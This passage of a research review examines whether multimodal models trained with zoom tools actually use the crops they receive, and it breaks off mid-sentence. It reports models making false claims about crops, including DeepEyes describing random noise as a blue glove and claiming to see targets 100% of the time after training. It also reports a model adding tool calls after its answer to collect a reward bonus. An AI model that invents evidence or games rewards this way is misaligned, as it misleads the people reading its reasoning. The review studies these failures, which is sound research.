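| Mini-o3 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 87.8 | 51.2 |

Missing answers explain most of the fall for the Qwen3-VL models but only a fifth of it for Mini-o3. Wang and colleagues say the rest is consistent with the loss of useful visual evidence, but that other reactions to the wrong crops may also contribute.

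Those other reactions probably account for most of the drop in accuracy. If wrong crops only deprived a model of evidence, its accuracy should fall to about its tool-free level. Qwen3-VL-8B would then have lost 6.9 points, but it lost 18.1. Mini-o3 would have lost 5.5 points, but it lost 51.2. These expected losses are approximate because the tool-free test used a different prompt. Still, the wrong crops evidently hurt accuracy beyond withholding evidence, perhaps because the model had to answer after a dozen irrelevant pictures and its own failed attempts to interpret them.

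These models clearly react to what a crop shows, which the V\* result doesn't establish for DeepEyes. But a fall of 64.2 points doesn't mean that real crops add 64.2 points of accuracy.

The kind of replacement also matters. With plain black crops, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% on V\*, twice its score with random crops. In its published rollout for the glove question, it apologises for a technical problem with the image and answers from the original picture. A black square looks like a tool failure, but an ordinary-looking crop of the wrong place looks like a reason to search again. Black crops didn't help Mini-o3, which scored only 13.6% with them. Shao and colleagues point out that a model trained with real crops may also do badly because corrupted ones are unfamiliar, a problem that training without crops avoids.

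### Larger models and harder questions

In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, black images in place of the zoomed crops. The models still scored between 75.9% and 87.4% on V\*. The researchers take this as evidence that V\* can largely be solved without the crops.

That is right about the level of accuracy, but the crops still mattered. With real crops, the same models scored between 91.6% and 97.4%. Blank crops lowered accuracy by between 5.2 points (Doubao-Seed-1.8) and 21.5 points (GPT-5.4), even though V\* leaves little room for crops to help.

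Chen and colleagues built their own benchmark, also called VisualNeedle, to leave more room. It has 300 questions about crowded street scenes, bookshelves, maps and documents, and in 99% of them the target covers at most 1% of the picture. The question writers checked that the answers weren't visible at a glance.

| Model | Question only (%) | Picture, no tool (%) | Black crops (%) | Real crops (%) |
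|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.67 | 16.33 | 12.00 | 56.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.67 | 15.11 | 13.33 | 48.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.33 | 14.33 | 8.33 | 31.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 5.67 | 8.33 | 7.67 | 11.44 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro depended on its crops for most of its right answers here, so a small effect on V\* may be due more to the questions than to the model. The benefit of real crops varied widely between models, and Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking gained very little.

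For some models on HR-Bench, black crops did more than remove evidence. Kimi K2.5 scored 42.5% with the question alone, but 36.5% with the whole picture and black crops. It should have been able to ignore the black crops and do at least as well as without a picture. This is further evidence that the disruption itself causes part of the drop in scores in such tests.

### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing every crop changes everything that follows, including how many calls the model makes. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the effect of one crop at a time, using what they call Visual Evidence Gain. They calculate it only for multiple-choice questions in the main analysis, as follows:

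1. Stop the rollout just before a call, add the marker that opens a final answer, and read the probabilities the model gives to options A, B, C and D.
2. Subtract the probability of the most likely wrong option from that of the right option. This is the right option's lead, which runs from −1 to +1.
3. Repeat the measurement after the call and its real crop.
4. Repeat it again after the same call and a crop from a random place, averaging over three random crops.

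Then:

Visual Evidence Gain = (lead after real crop − lead before call) − (lead after random crop − lead before call)

Suppose the right option's lead is 0.20 before the call, 0.80 after the real crop and 0.65 after a random one. The lead rises by 0.60 with the real crop and by 0.45 with the random one, so three quarters of the apparent benefit of zooming comes from something other than what the crop showed. Visual Evidence Gain is the difference between the two rises, 0.15. The lead before the call cancels out, so the measure is equal to 0.80 − 0.65.

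| Measure on V\* | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in lead after the real crop | +0.412 | +0.113 | +0.200 |
| Mean change in lead after a random crop | +0.359 | +0.051 | +0.001 |
| Mean Visual Evidence Gain | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with a gain within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls with a gain beyond 0.1 in either direction | 13% | 34% | 29% |

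DeepEyes behaves much like the worked example. Its lead rises a lot after a call, but nearly as much when the crop is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise after a random crop to the call itself, but some of it may come from how they measure it. DeepEyes almost always zooms before it answers, so forcing an answer before the call tests it at a point where it would not normally choose an option. Its confidence might rise after the call just because that is where it usually answers.

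This doesn't affect Visual Evidence Gain, which compares two measurements at the same point. The low figure for DeepEyes is therefore fairly good evidence that most of its crops do little. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the random crop added nothing on average, so nearly all of the rise came from the real crop's content.

Mini-o3's mean gain fell over the course of a search, from 0.104 on the first call to 0.070 on the second, 0.032 on the third and 0.011 from the fourth onwards. The share of calls that lowered the right option's lead by more than 0.05, compared with a random crop, rose from 11.1% to 20.6%. Later calls may be less useful because the questions that need them are harder, but these results give little support to the idea that Mini-o3 steadily gathers evidence during long searches.

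### Four groups of rollouts

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort rollouts into four groups. They treat a model as already confident if the right option's lead is above 0.95. Each rollout goes through the following rule and stops at the first step that applies:

1. If it contains no call, label it **No-call**.
2. If the lead was above 0.95 before the first call, or no call had a Visual Evidence Gain of at least 0.01, label it **Calling Without Looking**.
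3. If the model kept making calls after an earlier one had taken the lead above 0.95, or reached the call limit, label it **Looking Without Planning**.
4. Otherwise, label it **Calibrated**.

The shares on V\* were:

| Model | No-call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
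| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

Wang and colleagues classify a fifth of DeepEyes rollouts as No-call, but they also report that the model averages 1.0 calls per question and almost never makes two. If a fifth of rollouts had no calls, the average would be about 0.8. Perhaps those rollouts did contain calls that couldn't be scored.

They then divide the tool's benefit among the groups. Each group contributes its share of rollouts multiplied by the difference between accuracy with the tool and tool-free accuracy on the same questions. Qwen3-VL-8B's Calibrated rollouts make up 20.9% of the total and were 36.2 points more accurate with the tool, so they contribute 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points. The contributions in percentage points were:

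| Model | No-call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.2 | +2.0 | −0.9 | +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +7.6 | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | −0.3 | +1.9 | +0.6 | +3.3 | +5.5 |

Most of the overall gain comes from a minority of rollouts, but it makes zooming look useful in general, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title. The result held under most changes to the two thresholds. Calibrated rollouts also contributed the most for Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B on HR-Bench 4K.

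But the sorting rule partly guarantees this result. It uses the right answer to calculate the lead, so Calibrated rollouts are by definition ones where the model wasn't already confidently right and a crop moved it towards the right answer. The tool is most likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one in those rollouts. A model that was already confidently right before its first call would probably have been right without the tool too.

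For Mini-o3, tool calls were nearly as useful in one group as in another. The tool raised accuracy by 7.3 points on Calibrated rollouts, 5.9 on Looking Without Planning and 5.5 on Calling Without Looking. Calibrated rollouts contributed the most to the overall gain, mainly because there were more of them. The benefit per rollout differed sharply between groups only for the Qwen3-VL models.

### Is a confident call a wasted call?

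The label Calling Without Looking covers two different cases: either the model was unsure and no crop helped, or it was already confident of the right answer when it made its first call. The published counts of first calls imply that the second case accounts for 125 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 135 rollouts with this label, 39 of Mini-o3's 66 and 56 of DeepEyes's 139.

A zoom call can be useful as confirmation even when the model is already confident. Suppose a model is confident in its answers to 100 questions and 95 are right. It zooms in on every question and corrects four of its five mistakes, raising accuracy from 95% to 99%. The sorting rule labels the four corrected rollouts Calibrated and the 95 that were already right Calling Without Looking. Yet zooming in was equally reasonable in every case, because the model had no way to tell beforehand which answers were wrong.

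Whether the 95 confirmations were real depends on what the model would have done if a crop had contradicted its answer. Random crops don't contradict the answer, and Wang and colleagues did not test crops that do.

Their other results suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B does look at many of these crops. Random crops lowered its accuracy by 60.7 points, but only 29.3% of its rollouts fall outside the Calling Without Looking group. Even if all of those had changed from right to wrong, at least 31 points of the drop would have to come from rollouts inside the group, where the model was supposedly not looking. This figure is approximate because the two tests sampled separate rollouts. In those cases, the model apparently detected that the crop was wrong and kept searching. Visual Evidence Gain doesn't capture this because it requires an immediate choice between the options, before the model can continue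 searching.

The rule also mislabels rollouts in which the crop misleads the model. It requires at least one gain of 0.01 or more, and a gain is positive only if the crop favours the right option. If a model's only crop leads it to abandon a right answer, the gain might be −0.5, and the rule labels the rollout as one in which the model didn't look. In Qwen3-VL-8B's incorrect rollouts, the highest gain from any call averaged −0.43. There are few of these rollouts, since the model got 91.1% of the questions right, but the crop seems to have mattered a great deal in many of them.

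The label fits DeepEyes better. Most of its rollouts in this group began without high confidence, its crops rarely changed the lead, and replacing them did not change its accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found that, across DeepEyes, Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B, the eventual answer already appeared in the reasoning before the call in about 58% of rollouts labelled Calling Without Looking, compared with 28% of Calibrated ones. This supports the idea that many calls come after the model has chosen its answer, though a model may also state an answer and then use the crop to check it.

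### Are outcome rewards to blame?

Wang and colleagues suggest that outcome rewards cause both kinds of failure, because a right answer gets the same reward whether the model used the crop, ignored it or made redundant tool calls. This is consistent with how GRPO calculates advantages, but they present it as a hypothesis and trained no models to test it.

It also doesn't describe all of their models exactly. DeepEyes received a tool bonus on top of its outcome reward, and Pixel Reasoner had both a curiosity bonus and a penalty for extra operations. Liu and colleagues more specifically blame the fact that such rewards are given for including a crop, whether or not it is relevant.

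Their own training experiment is a partial test. They trained copies of one model from the same cold start with different rewards, then gave only the crops to a separate model and counted how often it could answer the question. On V\*, the crops were sufficient in 28.8% of cases after training with a plain outcome reward, 7.9% with Pixel Reasoner's curiosity reward, and 75.9% with a new reward for sufficient crops that also favoured small ones.

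So the reward clearly affects which crops a model requests, but this isn't enough to support the hypothesis, because a model can request a good crop and still ignore it. The new reward also scored almost exactly what the experiment measured. When Liu and colleagues replaced the crops of the model trained with this reward, its accuracy on V\* fell by 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for Pixel Reasoner. But they don't report the same test for the copies trained with the other rewards. Inserting mistakes into the text also hurt the new model more than Pixel Reasoner, by 17.8 points against 8.2, so the new model may have become more sensitive to corruption of any kind.

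*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* comes close to the missing experiment by comparing models trained with and without a small tool bonus in the reward. But neither reward depended on whether the model used the crop, and the paper's comparison measured the tool's effect on accuracy without replacing crops.

The training questions are another possible cause. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model has no reason to use its crops if it can answer the training questions without them. They compared two models trained with a plain outcome reward after the same cold start. For one, they kept selecting questions on which an ideal crop still helped the current model. That model scored 74.8% on HR-Bench 8K and the other scored 71.9%, while both scored 90.1% on V\*. The HR-Bench difference is in the expected direction but within the sampling error for 200 questions.

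The cold start may matter more than either selection or the reward. In the same study, a model trained with the cold start, a plain outcome reward and no selection correctly recognised whether a crop contained its target in 91.9% of cases. A model trained with selection and a more elaborate reward, but without the cold start, did so in only 51.9%. This result makes it hard to argue that outcome rewards inevitably teach a model to disregard its crops, although a model could recognise the target in a crop without basing its answer on it.

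A proper test would vary the reward and the questions separately:

1. Take one model with one cold start, and replace its crops before any reinforcement learning, in case it already ignores them.
2. Train copies with two rewards, one for right answers only and one that pays extra when the crop's content moves the model towards the right answer.
3. For each reward, train some copies on questions that need a crop and others on questions that don't, with several runs of each kind.
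4. Test every copy on the same new questions with real, random and contradictory crops, and require an answer each time.

If outcome rewards are the cause, the copies trained with them should follow contradictory crops less often than the other copies, even when their training questions required zooming. If the training questions are the cause, copies trained on questions that required zooming should follow contradictory crops more often under either reward.

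## Training a model that never receives the zoomed image

Replacing crops only at test time can confuse a model as well as deprive it of evidence. Shao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with TextCall (August 2026), which withholds crops in both training and testing, so the model is used to not receiving them. The model writes a call that gives the region it wants and its reason. The program runs the call but returns only the words "[Image output skipped]". The model keeps its first view of the whole picture throughout.

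### Matched training with and without crops

Shao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the cold-start examples of DeepEyesV2, in which calls take the form of Python code. They trained one copy on examples with the returned images and another on the same examples with the placeholder. They did this once with 9,500 examples, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and once with 65,000 examples, training the whole model. The percentages of correct answers were:

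| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Mean of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 80.63 | 71.25 | 68.62 | 73.93 |
| Untrained, offered tools | 62.83 | 54.75 | 50.00 | 60.85 |
| 9,500 examples, with crops | 71.73 | 63.00 | 54.00 | 64.39 |
| 9,500 examples, TextCall | 76.96 | 71.50 | 67.00 | 68.62 |
| 65,000 examples, with crops | 78.53 | 69.25 | 64.38 | 69.84 |
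| 65,000 examples, TextCall | 78.01 | 73.12 | 67.50 | 71.23 |

The other three benchmarks are MMStar, a general test, and the two parts of CV-Bench. With 9,500 training examples, TextCall answered ten more V\* questions correctly than the version with crops. With 65,000, it answered one fewer correctly, but its mean over the six benchmarks was 1.39 points higher, mostly because of HR-Bench. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of this size could be due to chance, but there is no sign that returning the crops helped. TextCall also took 2.9 seconds per V\* question, compared with 4.1 for the version with crops.

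Crops may still have contributed indirectly. TextCall replaces the returned image with a placeholder but keeps the rest of each example, including what the original model wrote after seeing the crop. An example might contain a call for a crop of a woman's handbag, the placeholder, and a sentence giving the bag's colour. Learning to write that sentence from the whole picture resembles the method of Wei and colleagues, who use crops to make training questions but never show the crops to the model they train. This training could also teach a model to describe crops it hasn't seen.

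### The untrained model does better

The main objection to this comparison is that the untrained model, answering directly, scores 80.63% on V\* (first row of the table), which is better than all four trained versions. Other groups report lower baselines for the same model, but Shao and colleagues measured this figure themselves.

Offering the untrained model tools lowered its V\* score to 62.83%, so supervised training mainly recovered accuracy lost to the tool format, and it did not recover all of it. On the V\* questions about relative position, where guessing would score 50%, the version trained on 65,000 examples with crops scored only 57.89%. The untrained model had scored 71.05% on these questions even when offered tools.

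One explanation is that V\* doesn't need crops. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* reports that the median V\* image has 3.38 million pixels, and it let its models take images of up to 3.92 million. At that limit, most V\* images reach the model at full size, so cropping them adds no new pixels.

But a crop can help without adding pixels. Real crops raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on V\* by about seven points, so they are useful on some V\* questions to a model that uses them well. The version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Shao and colleagues trained with crops evidently didn't use them well, so it is a weak baseline. The comparison shows that this particular training gained nothing from returned crops, a narrower result than the paper's title, *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, suggests.

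CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, is a partial exception. The untrained model scored 22.0%, while the 65,000-example version with crops scored 39.8% and TextCall scored 41.9%. This real improvement didn't require returned images. It may not have required calls either, but Shao and colleagues didn't test this by training a version on the same questions with ordinary text reasoning.

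### Reinforcement learning with and without crops

Shao and colleagues then trained both 65,000-example models with GRPO under the same settings. The reward was 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for correct formatting. The model given crops stopped making calls by step 300 and was still making none at step 800. TextCall stopped making calls at step 200 but had resumed by step 400. It made a call on an average of 83% of questions across the six benchmarks at step 700, and 75% at step 800.

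Shao and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model for about one pass through the data. Their reward had no tool bonus, and adding one might have delayed the collapse. Hong and colleagues did keep DeepEyesV2 making calls with real images, but their cold start was larger and included long reasoning examples that they haven't released. Shao and colleagues therefore claim only that their own two runs differed.

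Even that difference is hard to attribute to the crops. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B three different cold starts of 2,000 examples each, then trained all three versions with the same outcome reward and always returned the crops. When the tool-using examples had one call each, the model made calls in about 75% of rollouts after training. With two or three calls per example, the figure was about 20%, and with four or more it was below 10%. So models that receive crops can end up near either of Shao and colleagues' results.

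Hu and colleagues also derive a simple formula for an idealized version of this training on a single question:

rate of change of *I* = *I* × (1 − *I*) × (*C* − *D*)

*I* is the share of rollouts that contain a call, *C* is the accuracy of those rollouts, and *D* is the accuracy of the rest. If half of the rollouts contain a call, and those are right 60% of the time while the others are right 70% of the time, the rate of change is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.025, so calls become rarer. If the two kinds of rollout are equally accurate, training doesn't raise or lower the call rate.

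This suggests that TextCall's calls may survive because a placeholder, unlike a bad crop, can't mislead the model, so the calls do too little harm for training to remove them.

The accuracy figures provide little evidence that the calls TextCall still made after reinforcement learning were useful. It scored 81.68% on V\*, two questions better than the untrained model, but its six-benchmark mean fell from 71.2% to 69.3%. On the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench, it made a call on 98.8% of questions and its accuracy fell from 73.67% to 56.83%, compared with 84.83% for the untrained model. The version that had stopped making calls scored 75.4% on V\*, lower than TextCall, but 76.6% on HR-Bench 4K, where TextCall scored 73.88%.

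### Does writing the call do the work?

Shao and colleagues propose the Tool-Call Scaffold Hypothesis to explain their results. Before it receives a crop, the model has already written where to look, what to find and why. They suggest that this text produces the benefit usually credited to the crop. This is plausible because words such as "the rider at the lower left" stay in the model's context and could steer its attention to the right image tokens when it answers.

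To test it, they had Gemini 3 Flash answer the questions from 1,000 DeepEyesV2 training examples, varying what it was given. It got 51.2% right from the question alone and 73.5% with the picture. Without the picture, but with the reasoning and crop code that the original model had written up to its first call, it got 73.1%. With both the picture and that text, it got 79.4%. The paper concludes that the text can replace the image.

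However, this audit uses the original image, so it doesn't measure what a crop adds. The text may also describe what was in the image, because it came from a model that had seen it. If the reasoning mentions a woman "with a white handbag", Gemini can give the bag's colour without any guidance about where to look. Shao and colleagues checked the crop code for the final answer and found it in five of the 1,000 examples, but they don't report the same check for the reasoning.

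They also trained models on the 9,500 TextCall examples with parts of the text removed. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| What the training examples kept | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | CV-Bench, 2D part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and coordinates | 76.96 | 71.50 | 70.93 |
| Reasoning only | 67.02 | 72.12 | 59.81 |
| Coordinates only | 64.92 | 65.50 | 55.08 |
| Neither | 79.06 | 72.62 | 63.21 |

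Shao and colleagues emphasize the first three rows, where removing either part lowers average accuracy. But on V\* and HR-Bench 4K, the model trained with neither part did best. They explain that this model had nothing to learn from its examples and fell back on answering directly. That is probably right, but it means the text didn't improve accuracy on these two benchmarks. The low scores in the middle rows may just show that imitating half-emptied examples does harm. The text has a clear advantage over the empty examples only on the 2D part of CV-Bench, where the untrained model scores 75.45%, higher than any version in the table.

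Shao and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates have to be correct. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 3,300 examples with either the correct coordinates or coordinates shuffled between examples, so that a call might point to empty sky. Over three runs each, the models averaged 78.3% with correct coordinates and 78.6% with shuffled ones. The researchers infer that coordinates, even wrong ones, act as a cue to choose some region before answering. But a third version with no coordinates scored 77.9%, so even the cue made little difference. They repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the full 9,500 examples and again found no benefit from correct coordinates, although only 2,193 of those examples contain a crop call.

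This evidence counts against the idea that TextCall's training taught the model where to look, though a model's own coordinates may still help it answer a question.

Hu and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that the text before a call matters. Their examples with a single call had an average of 623 tokens of reasoning before it, while those with four or more calls had only 161 before each. They ranked the many-call examples by the length of this reasoning and kept the top ones, about a quarter of the original training text. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on this selection was more accurate on all five benchmarks than the one trained on the full set, and the method also beat random selection. This fits the view that reasoning makes calls more useful, though examples with longer reasoning may also be better in other ways. These models still received their crops,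 so the result can't show that the text would work alone.

### What a task that needs crops would look like

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks may not include tasks that depend on returned images. They suggest tasks whose evidence is hard to put into words, such as comparing slightly different curves in two architectural drawings or imagining how an object looks when folded. But a TextCall model keeps the original picture, so it doesn't have to put everything it sees into words. A more direct test would use evidence that is missing from the first view.

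Suppose a car's number plate is legible in the original photograph but not after the system shrinks the picture. The model may find the car and write a correct zoom call, but if the call returns only "[Image output skipped]", the model still can't read the number. It might be able to read it in a crop from the original.

Cui and colleagues found that answering a question starts to require the original pixels when the decisive detail is smaller than about one patch. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) creates this situation in training by giving the model a low-detail version of the whole image and taking crops from the full-resolution original.

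*$R^2$* (2026), a study of redundant zooming, uses a broader definition of a necessary crop. The crop must clarify a relevant detail that a careful reader would have struggled to make out before. A correct answer doesn't show that the crop was necessary, because the model may have guessed or relied on what it had already seen. A crop that only enlarges existing pixels can still meet this definition.

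*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* built a benchmark that comes close to this. Each picture is a grid of numbered cells showing either a chihuahua's face or a blueberry muffin, which look alike from a distance. The model has to say which of the two is in a given cell, so guessing scores 50%. The study trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a DeepEyes-style bonus and a single call per question, and another without the tool. The percentages of correct answers were:

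| Grid | Zoom-trained, with crops | Zoom-trained, tool-free | Trained without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 79.00 | 85.50 | 83.50 |
| 8 × 8 | 88.50 | 67.25 | 75.00 |
| 16 × 16 | 75.25 | 56.25 | 58.50 |

Crops helped a lot on the crowded grids and hurt when one animal or muffin filled the picture, as one would expect if the model uses what the crop shows. But on ordinary benchmarks, Mini-o3 scored 18.6 points higher than its starting model, and the model trained from the same start without the tool scored 15.0 points higher. Further training also narrowed the gap on the grids, raising the score without the tool to 81.75% on the 8 × 8 grids and 63.75% on the 16 × 16 grids.

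A model may zoom poorly even when the task rewards zooming. On the 8 × 8 grids, Pixel Reasoner scored 65.5% with crops and 66.5% without them. Across the models tested, accuracy closely followed how much of the target cell the last crop covered (correlation 0.93).

These grids still aren't the strictest test, because the photographs in them were originally only 186 pixels wide. In an 8 × 8 grid, a cell is about 247 pixels wide even after the system shrinks the largest pictures, so the crop mainly enlarges detail the model already had. A model trained with TextCall could in principle learn to do without the crop. That seems less likely on VisualNeedle, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 56% to 12% when its crops were blacked out. Nobody appears to have trained a model with TextCall on such questions, which would be the most informative next experiment.

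### An agent that gets its crops in words

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images via Self-Calling Agent*, had already built a system whose main model never receives a crop. The main model writes a type of task, a question and the corners of a box. A second copy of the model receives only the cropped region and the question, and replies in words. The main model then continues from that reply. For example, to find the colour of a motorcyclist's helmet, the main model might specify a box in the lower left of the picture and ask "What colour is the helmet?", and the copy might reply "white".

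The researchers trained the main model with GRPO and a bonus for tool calls. At first, the model answered without the tool and then added calls after its answer, which still earned the bonus, so the researchers restricted the bonus to calls made before the answer. The finished system scored 91.6% on V\*, compared with 90.1% for DeepEyes, a difference of three questions. On HR-Bench 4K, it scored 77.0% and DeepEyes scored 75.1%. Both systems scored 72.6% on HR-Bench 8K.

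Yang and colleagues attribute the good results to text-only reasoning being easier to train, and report using about a quarter of the computing time. But their run also used fewer rollouts, about 36,000 compared with 328,000 for DeepEyes, which alone could account for the saving. The accuracy advantage also depended on the training data. When they included the general reasoning problems from DeepEyes's training data, their system scored 74.4% on HR-Bench 4K and 70.3% on HR-Bench 8K, slightly below DeepEyes on both.

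Shao and colleagues cite this system as evidence that returned pixels contribute little, but it is weak evidence because the copies see the crops and pass on what they find. The system shows that a short description can replace a crop on these benchmarks, as Wang, Ding and colleagues found in 2024 when they gave models written descriptions of the relevant objects. TextCall makes the stronger claim that the model needs neither the crop nor a description of it. Replacing the copies' replies with a placeholder, in both training and testing, would test that claim on a system more accurate than its untrained starting model.

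## What models say they see in the zoomed image

A model usually describes the crop it has received before it answers, but it can invent that description. Anyone reading the rollout will tend to take the description as the reason for the answer. When Wang and colleagues sent DeepEyes random pixel noise instead of a crop of a glove, it wrote that the glove was blue with a smooth, pliable texture and answered "rubber", which it had already suggested before making the tool call.

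Whether a model describes a crop correctly is separate from whether it uses the crop to answer. For example, an experimenter could replace the crop of the motorcyclist's white helmet with one that shows a red helmet. A model that writes "the helmet is red" and answers "red" has described the crop correctly and used it. If it writes that the crop shows a red helmet but answers "white", the description is true, but the crop did not affect the answer. If it writes that the crop shows a white helmet, the description is false, even though the helmet in the original photograph is white.

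In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues studied whether models describe zoomed images accurately. They call a model faithful if what it writes matches the crops it received. By this definition, a model that zooms in on the wrong place is still faithful if it reports that the target isn't in the crop.

### Testing for presence and absence

They tested DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, CodeV and their own model, FaithTwI. CodeV, which Hou, Xu and colleagues present in *CodeV* (2025), crops images by writing code, and its training rewarded crops that showed something relevant. The test uses V\*, where each target comes with a box that marks its location:

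1. The model works on a question until it makes its first call.
2. The experimenters return either a crop centred on the target or a crop from a random place that doesn't contain it.
3. The model writes its next stretch of reasoning.
4. Another language model, the judge, decides whether this text claims that the target is visible.

Two error rates summarise the results:

false negative rate = denials of a visible target ÷ all crops that contain the target

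false positive rate = claims to see an absent target ÷ all crops that don't contain it

Recognition accuracy is the share of all these crops for which the model is right about whether the target is there. Half of the crops contain the target, so a model that always claims to see it scores 50%, as does one that always denies it. Zhao and colleagues also tried plain grey and black images, which don't count towards recognition accuracy. The results in percent were:

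| Model | False negatives | False positives, random crop | False positives, grey image | False positives, black image | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 70.8 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 55.2 |
| FaithTwI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 94.5 |

DeepEyes almost always claims to see the target, so its claim carries no information about the crop. CodeV has the opposite bias and usually denies a target that is in plain view. Either error rate alone would make one of these models look excellent. (The paper's introduction gives 98.8% for both DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, but the table shows that this figure belongs to DeepEyes.)

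Pixel Reasoner's results are harder to explain. The model rejected 43% of the random crops but only about 5% of the grey and black images. Perhaps a random crop shows other objects that conflict with what the model was about to write, whereas a blank image contains nothing to contradict it. *MIRAGE* (2026) similarly reports that models given no image often describe one from which their answer would follow, and that these descriptions look no different from descriptions of real images.

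Models also claim to see absent things when they haven't zoomed in. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) edited an essential part out of each picture and asked models whether it was visible. Every model was right less than 75% of the time, and the worst was right 44% of the time.

To check the judge, four people labelled 672 responses without knowing which model had written them. On replaced images, they agreed with the judge 95.6% of the time, so automatic scoring does not explain the large differences in the table.

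### The models' own crops

Random crops may be unusually easy or strange inputs, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on the first crops the models had requested themselves. They counted a crop as showing the target if it covered at least 90% of the target's box and as missing it if it covered less than 10%, and left out the rest. The first column below comes from the human annotators, who labelled a smaller sample. All figures are percentages.

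| Model | Crops that show the target | False negatives | False positives | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 66.3 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 73.9 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 52.4 | 2.8 | 91.9 | 54.6 |
| CodeV | 67.5 | 84.1 | 10.7 | 31.6 |
| FaithTwI | 90.9 | 6.1 | 18.2 | 93.3 |

Recognition accuracy is misleading because it depends on where the models zoom. DeepEyes scores 73.9% because it reports seeing the target in almost every crop, and most of its crops do contain it. CodeV's crops contain the target about as often, but it has the lowest score because it reports the target absent when it is there. FaithTwI's false positive rate of 18.2% represents four false positives among only 22 crops that missed the target.

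Pixel Reasoner's false positive rate is much higher when its own crops miss the target than with random crops (91.9% against 56.9%). A model's own misses probably land close to the target or on something similar, which makes them harder to notice. If so, the random-crop test underestimates how often Pixel Reasoner makes false claims in ordinary use.

The annotators found that, after cropping the wrong region, DeepEyes continued as if the target were in the picture in 90.9% of cases and never zoomed again. Pixel Reasoner continued as if the target were there in 85.3% of cases. FaithTwI zoomed again in 92.4% and CodeV in 76.2%, but CodeV's retries are weak evidence that it checks the crop, because it also rejects most crops that do show the target.

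DeepEyes often has an answer before it receives a crop. In one rollout, it wrote that a cart was green and named the matching option as correct before making its zoom call. The judge found an answer in the reasoning before the first call on 88.0% of questions, and in 95.2% of those cases the final answer was the same. This can explain why DeepEyes describes crops as confirming its answer. Early answers can't explain why the descriptions from Pixel Reasoner and FaithTwI differ greatly in accuracy, since both models had an answer before the crop at similarly low rates (21.8% and 20.4% of questions).

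### False claims grew as DeepEyes trained

When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, they also tracked its claims about the crops, testing the model every ten steps. The change in percent over the 80 steps was as follows:

| Measure on V\* | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 71.9 | 83.3 |
| False negatives | 24.6 | 0 |
| False positives | 51.7 | 100 |

The untrained model was poor at recognising whether a crop contained the target, but better than chance. If crops with and without the target were equally common, its accuracy would have been about 62%. By the end of training, it described every first crop as containing the target, which would lower its accuracy to 50% on the same assumption. Training removed this limited ability even though the model's answers improved.

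By the end of training, the crops also made little difference to accuracy. The model scored 85.5% on V\* with the tool and 83.3% without it. On HR-Bench 4K, it scored 71.5% with the tool and 73.5% without it.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions are the cause. If a model can answer a question from the whole picture, it gets the reward whether or not it interprets the crop correctly. As the model improves, it can answer more questions this way. Zheng and colleagues had selected questions on which a correct crop helped, but they applied this filter only once, before training, and only to the photograph questions. Guo and colleagues' results for DeepEyesV2 and Thyme also suggest that many questions can be answered without the tool.

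This explains why training doesn't stop false claims, but not why they rise to 100%. To rise that far, false claims have to earn more reward than honest reports, which could happen if looking again carries some risk. Suppose all 16 rollouts on a question contain a call, and the first crop misses the target in four of them. In two of the four, the model claims to see the target and answers immediately. In the other two, it reports the miss and zooms again. The other 12 rollouts answer correctly.

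If the question is answerable from the whole picture, both false claims lead to right answers. Let one of the two longer searches go wrong, perhaps because a later crop confuses the model. If the answer is visible only in a crop, both false claims lead to wrong guesses, while both honest reports lead to a second crop and a right answer. GRPO then gives these average advantages:

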